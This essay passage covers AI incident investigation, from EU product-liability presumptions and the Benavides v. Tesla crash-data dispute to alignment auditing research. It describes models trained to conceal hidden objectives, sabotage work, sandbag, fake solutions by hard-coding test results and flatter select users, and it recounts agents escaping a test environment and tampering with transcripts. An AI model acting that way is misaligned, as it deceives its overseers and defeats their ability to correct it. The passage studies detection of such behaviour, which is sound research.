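The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with missing evidence differently. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must normally prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

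Someone with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that the point is at least likely but, even after disclosure, would find it excessively difficult to prove, for instance because the technology is too complex. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

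Suppose a kitchen robot burns its owner, who can't tell whether the robot's vision model mistook a hand for a pan or its rules allowed it to move too close to people. Under the directive, if an expert shows that some kind of defect is likely, and proving more would be excessively difficult, the court can find for the owner without knowing which it was. The directive has one test for both manufacturing and design defects, whereas American courts generally have to decide which kind they are dealing with.

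The presumption is a sensible way to share the burden of proof, since the manufacturer has the logs and the owner can show only the burn. It may also encourage companies to keep better records, because they will need them to rebut it. But a court can decide a case on a presumption without establishing what happened, so an engineer who reads the judgment may still not know whether to retrain the vision model or rewrite the rules.

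### The data in Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 a Tesla Model S drove through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on. The driver was reaching for a dropped phone while pressing the accelerator.

On those facts alone, the crash looked like driver error, perhaps combined with a failure to detect the parked car. The car had recorded much more, but Tesla said for years that it could not find the detailed crash data. Experts for the plaintiffs then recovered information from the car's Autopilot computer showing that the car had sent Tesla a file of crash data within minutes of the impact and deleted its own copy. Tesla later found the file on its servers and denied having hidden it.

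The plaintiffs used the recovered data to argue that Autopilot had stayed on even though the car had detected the obstacle ahead and its map marked the area as one where automatic steering should be restricted. If they were right, better detection would not have been enough. The dispute was then about whether Tesla should have let Autopilot operate on that road and how the car should have warned its driver, both of which are questions about the specification. Tesla answered that the driver was responsible and had overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator.

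In August 2025 a federal jury found that the car's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings. It assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility and the driver the rest. Tesla's share of the damages, including a punitive award, was about $243 million. Under the new EU directive, failing to disclose such a file could itself lead a court to presume a defect. The victims might then win compensation even if nobody recovered the data, but they would not learn whether the car had detected what was in front of it.

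## Experiments in which investigators search for a planted objective

Investigators of a real incident, such as the attacks by Anthropic's models on outside companies, can't check their diagnosis against a known answer. To test methods of diagnosis, researchers use an *auditing game*. They train a language model to have a hidden aim, give it to investigators who don't know the aim, and count how often the investigators find it.

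In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described a game that later studies build on. They trained a model to conceal its objective, which was to exploit flaws in a reward model. Three of the four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

The result shows that people can find a concealed objective, but four teams and one model are too few to give a reliable success rate. If a method worked half the time, at least three of four teams would still succeed with it about 31% of the time. People can't play again once they know the answer, and expert investigators are hard to recruit, so researchers have turned to AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed.

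### Automated investigators

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced an agent that played the same game. It could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which put a model's internal activity into a form people can read. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. Agents often stuck to an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

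Running more agents helps only if there is a way to identify the right answer among their results. Ten independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include at least one success about 75% of the time, but an investigator would have to choose among up to ten different explanations. Anthropic also developed and tested the agent on the same game, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

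Anthropic found that interpretability and *semantic search* were key to finding the planted objective. Semantic search finds passages in the training data by their meaning, even if they don't use the investigator's exact words. It's powerful when researchers have planted an objective by training the model on documents that describe it, because the answer is more or less written in the data. An investigator of the flattering GPT-4o would have had a harder search, because thumbs-up ratings don't include any text that describes an objective of flattering people.

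### Success rates by method

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a collection of 56 models, to compare methods on more than one hidden aim. Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, including deferring to users who are wrong, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and faking solutions to impossible programming problems.

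The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned it from conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, and others from documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown it. The researchers then trained every model to conceal its behaviour, using either a weaker method, in which the model imitated answers that did not reveal the behaviour, or a stronger one that also penalised answers that revealed it. With 14 behaviours and four combinations of training methods, this produced 56 models.

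The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, which examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model and write the model's system prompt. At the end it submitted up to ten guesses, and the researchers counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right.

| Added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 35.5% |
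| Text completion, with generated prompts | The model continues plain text instead of answering as an assistant | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with generated prompts | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | The investigator chooses the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three, without generated prompts | The investigator has to think of its own inputs | 34.5% to 35.0% |
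| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | The investigator reads about conversations that Petri has already had with the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The researchers alter the model's internal activity to push it towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best methods need control over how the model receives its input, but no access to its internals. In all three, a second language model wrote a wide range of prompts and ran every one. Without this second model, the investigator often neglected its tool, and it never used text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

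User sampling worked especially well on a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary chat rarely exposed this, because an investigator had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. When the model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they worked there. The investigator then made the same claim, noticed the praise, and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

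Asking a model directly is less dependable. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a blog post on the project that, before the concealment training, models trained on documents admitted to their behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations in response to about 9%. After the stronger concealment training, the figures were about 2% and 1%. When honesty steering was used to push harder for an admission, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time following these up.

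The way researchers trained the models affected the investigator's success rate as much as the tools did. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with weaker concealment, but in 22.2% on models trained on conversations with stronger concealment. In the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The success rate on one kind of model with a planted objective is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another kind, let alone on a model that acquired its objective by accident.

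### Reading a model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, it represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. These lists are unreadable as they stand, partly because each number can play a part in many different concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites the list as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary of patterns, called features:

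x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here *x* is the list of activations, each *d* is a pattern from the dictionary, and each *f* is how strongly that pattern is present. Researchers typically train the autoencoder to minimise

‖x − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ · Σ|fᵢ|.

The first term is the error in rebuilding *x*. The second penalizes using many features at once, so a larger λ leaves fewer of them active. A language model then labels each feature based on the text that activates it.

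One AuditBench model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator found this behaviour in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw active features for AI governance and regulation, asked the model about AI policy, and found the behaviour in eight runs. Generated prompts with prefilling or text completion did better still, with 15 successes each.

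Autoencoder features reveal the topic a model is handling more readily than its aim. In a model that faked solutions by hard-coding the expected test results, the autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. Someone who already suspected cheating would have found the same features very suggestive.

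Newer tools produce sentences instead of labels. An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and using one raised the success rate on the regulation model to 14 out of 16. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool made from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns the activations into a written description, and the other is used to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

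That reward doesn't directly require the description to be true or even readable, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training. In an auditing game with a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool outperformed agents without it and could succeed without seeing the training data. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool also detected cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods, which is necessary because a fluent description can be wrong.

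Across AuditBench, tools that used internal activity helped mainly where the investigator's task was already easiest. On document-trained models with weaker concealment, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With stronger concealment, the investigator did slightly worse with them than with chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained ones. This pattern probably explains much of the difference from Anthropic's 2025 result, since the model in that experiment had the kind of document training that leaves the clearest traces.

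### Behaviour that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested the same sort of tools on odd behaviour that language models had developed without anyone planting it. Its examples came from an automated process that spots a strange answer, changes one part of the prompt, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

In one case, Google's model Gemma 3 27B had to explain a line of code that picks a random number. For the inputs 10 and 2, the code gives a whole number from 2 to 11, but 26 of Gemma's 30 answers gave 2 to 9 or made a similar mistake. The inputs were named "max" and "min", and when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 answers had the mistake. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic, which is an execution failure. In another case, a model whose system prompt told it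 to reply with "NO other text" invented a file name. Without that rule, it reported that the file was missing, so the instruction was at fault.

The researchers then gave an AI agent a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked it to predict whether the change would alter the behaviour. Some agents could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder. None of these tools improved the predictions. The result was the same for two target models, for predictors from three companies, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better settings.

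The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Output from natural-language autoencoders stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that did alter the behaviour. A planted objective is easier to spot than a cause already in the prompt because it tends to show up as something that doesn't belong. For example, if the output mentions bottled water during a conversation about tax, an investigator has an obvious lead.

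This is strong evidence against relying on these tools when an investigator can change the prompt. The automated investigations cost about $1 to $2 each, and their results are direct measurements. The evidence against the tools is weaker for causes that no change of prompt can isolate, such as an unspoken belief that a situation is a test. Interpretability would be most useful in those cases, but its answers are also hardest to check there. Karvonen and colleagues also allowed the tools only to read activations. Altering the activations and observing the effects might have revealed more, but it would have been close to running the experiment the agent was supposed to predict.

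They also tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. They trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers, then trained each on the same data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. A model's explanation of its behaviour may therefore be useful, but on this evidence it deserves no more trust than an explanation from an outsider who has studied the same behaviour.

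### When nobody knows whether there is anything to find

Planted objectives may also be easy to find because the models show obvious signs of them. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested models with planted gender or racial bias in a clinical setting. An auditing agent's success had a correlation of 0.79 with how readily the models put their bias into words. Among the models with gender bias, one interpretability tool revealed less about the bias in those that had kept more of their original conversational quality. So clumsy training may make a planted objective easier to detect, and a developer's normal training may leave fewer signs.

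Investigators in these games also know there is something to find. Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the investigator would report a hidden aim in a model without one. Suppose a method finds the aim in 58% of models that have one, and wrongly reports one in 20% of models that don't. About 74% of its reports would be right if half of all models had a hidden aim, but only about 3% would be right if one model in 100 did.

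A model involved in an incident is more likely to have a hidden aim than one picked at random. But investigators have also traced bad behaviour in real incidents to a faulty compiler and to retired instructions in a prompt. They therefore need methods that can return "no hidden aim" as a result, and only games that include harmless models test whether a method can do so.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide the sabotage, and included two harmless models alongside them. One researcher, helped by an automated tester, identified all five correctly within two hours. The tester's own report and average scores pointed to only one of the saboteurs.

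The tester generated about 2,100 transcripts, and its notes on each one almost always flagged sabotage where it occurred, but its summary obscured this evidence. Many other transcripts contained milder misbehaviour, including some from the harmless models, so a few examples of sabotage barely affected the averages. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. An incident investigator who receives only a summary from an automated tool could easily miss similar sabotage.

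Concealment makes the problem much harder. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), investigators correctly classified only one of five models at first and two of five after further work, and they raised false alarms about harmless models.

### From an aim to its origin

Identifying a model's objective doesn't show how the model acquired it. An investigator succeeds on AuditBench by naming the planted behaviour, whether the model learned it from conversations or from documents. In both cases, the training taught the behaviour the researchers intended. None of the 56 models was designed as a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which the training signal is correct but the model learns a different objective, so the benchmark can't show whether an investigator would recognise one.

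Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur models come closer to testing this, though not by design. Their training included examples of normal, helpful work on coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, yet the models also sabotaged some unrelated tasks. An investigator who saw only the damaged code couldn't tell which sabotage the models had been trained to do and which had spread to other tasks without such training. The spread also made the models easier to catch.

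*Training-data attribution* could help with this question. It estimates which training examples were most responsible for a particular output. The exact answer would come from a counterfactual rerun, in which engineers remove an example, train the model again and see how much the output's probability changes. That is far too expensive to do for every example. The classic approximation, based on *influence functions*, is

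Δf ≈ (1/n) · ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z).

Here Δf is the estimated change in the log-probability *f* of the output when engineers remove example *z* from a training set of *n* examples. L(z) is the model's error on that example. The gradient ∇ measures how a quantity responds to small changes in each of the model's weights, and H measures the curvature of the average error as the weights change. If Δf is strongly negative, the example made the output more likely.

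Unlike semantic search, this method can find an influential example that looks nothing like the output. But it assumes that training has reached the lowest average error, which is doubtful for a language model, and H is too large to calculate exactly. Also, if a thousand examples produce the same habit, removing any one changes almost nothing, so engineers need to consider them as a group.

An investigator would still have to read the examples that attribution identified and judge them. If they were flattering answers with high scores, the training signal would be at fault. For the CoinRun agent that ran to the wall, they would be levels where the agent had rightly earned a reward for reaching the coin. If the investigator found nothing wrong with the influential examples, that would be evidence of faulty generalisation. For a model trained by reinforcement learning, attribution would also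 require the developer to have kept the model's answers and their scores from training.

One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' cases shows why the training data matter. A Claude model sometimes answered English requests in Russian. The researchers traced this to training examples in which someone had translated the request into English but left the answer untranslated. The model had learned what those examples taught, so the fault was in the training signal. The foreign text in Claude's answers in 2025 came instead from a server configuration. The symptoms look much the same, but fixing the first problem requires cleaning the data and retraining, while fixing the second requires changing a setting.

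Karvonen and colleagues question how much interpretability contributed to the Russian case. They found that another model, Claude Opus, could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone, as it could in the other three published cases they examined. A good guess is still useful, but the conclusive evidence is in the training data.

### Interpretability in real investigations

Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on fully explaining how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now puts more effort into research that could help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

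One of Lindsey's reasons is the growing need to find the root causes of incidents in which models attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Another is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Some of Anthropic's monitoring already uses tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

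That also seems a fair assessment of their value as evidence after an incident. Investigators can use a reading of a model's internal activity to decide what to test next, and it deserves more weight when a rerun or the training data supports it. On its own, it is too weak to establish that the model had a wrong objective, and failing to find one is even weaker evidence that the fault was only in execution.

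Investigators may not get to use these tools. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that METR's 91-page report never mentions interpretability, and that METR found signs of tampering by the agents in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR couldn't question the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators therefore had to rely mostly on what the agents had written, whereas even the simplest auditing game allows follow-up questions.
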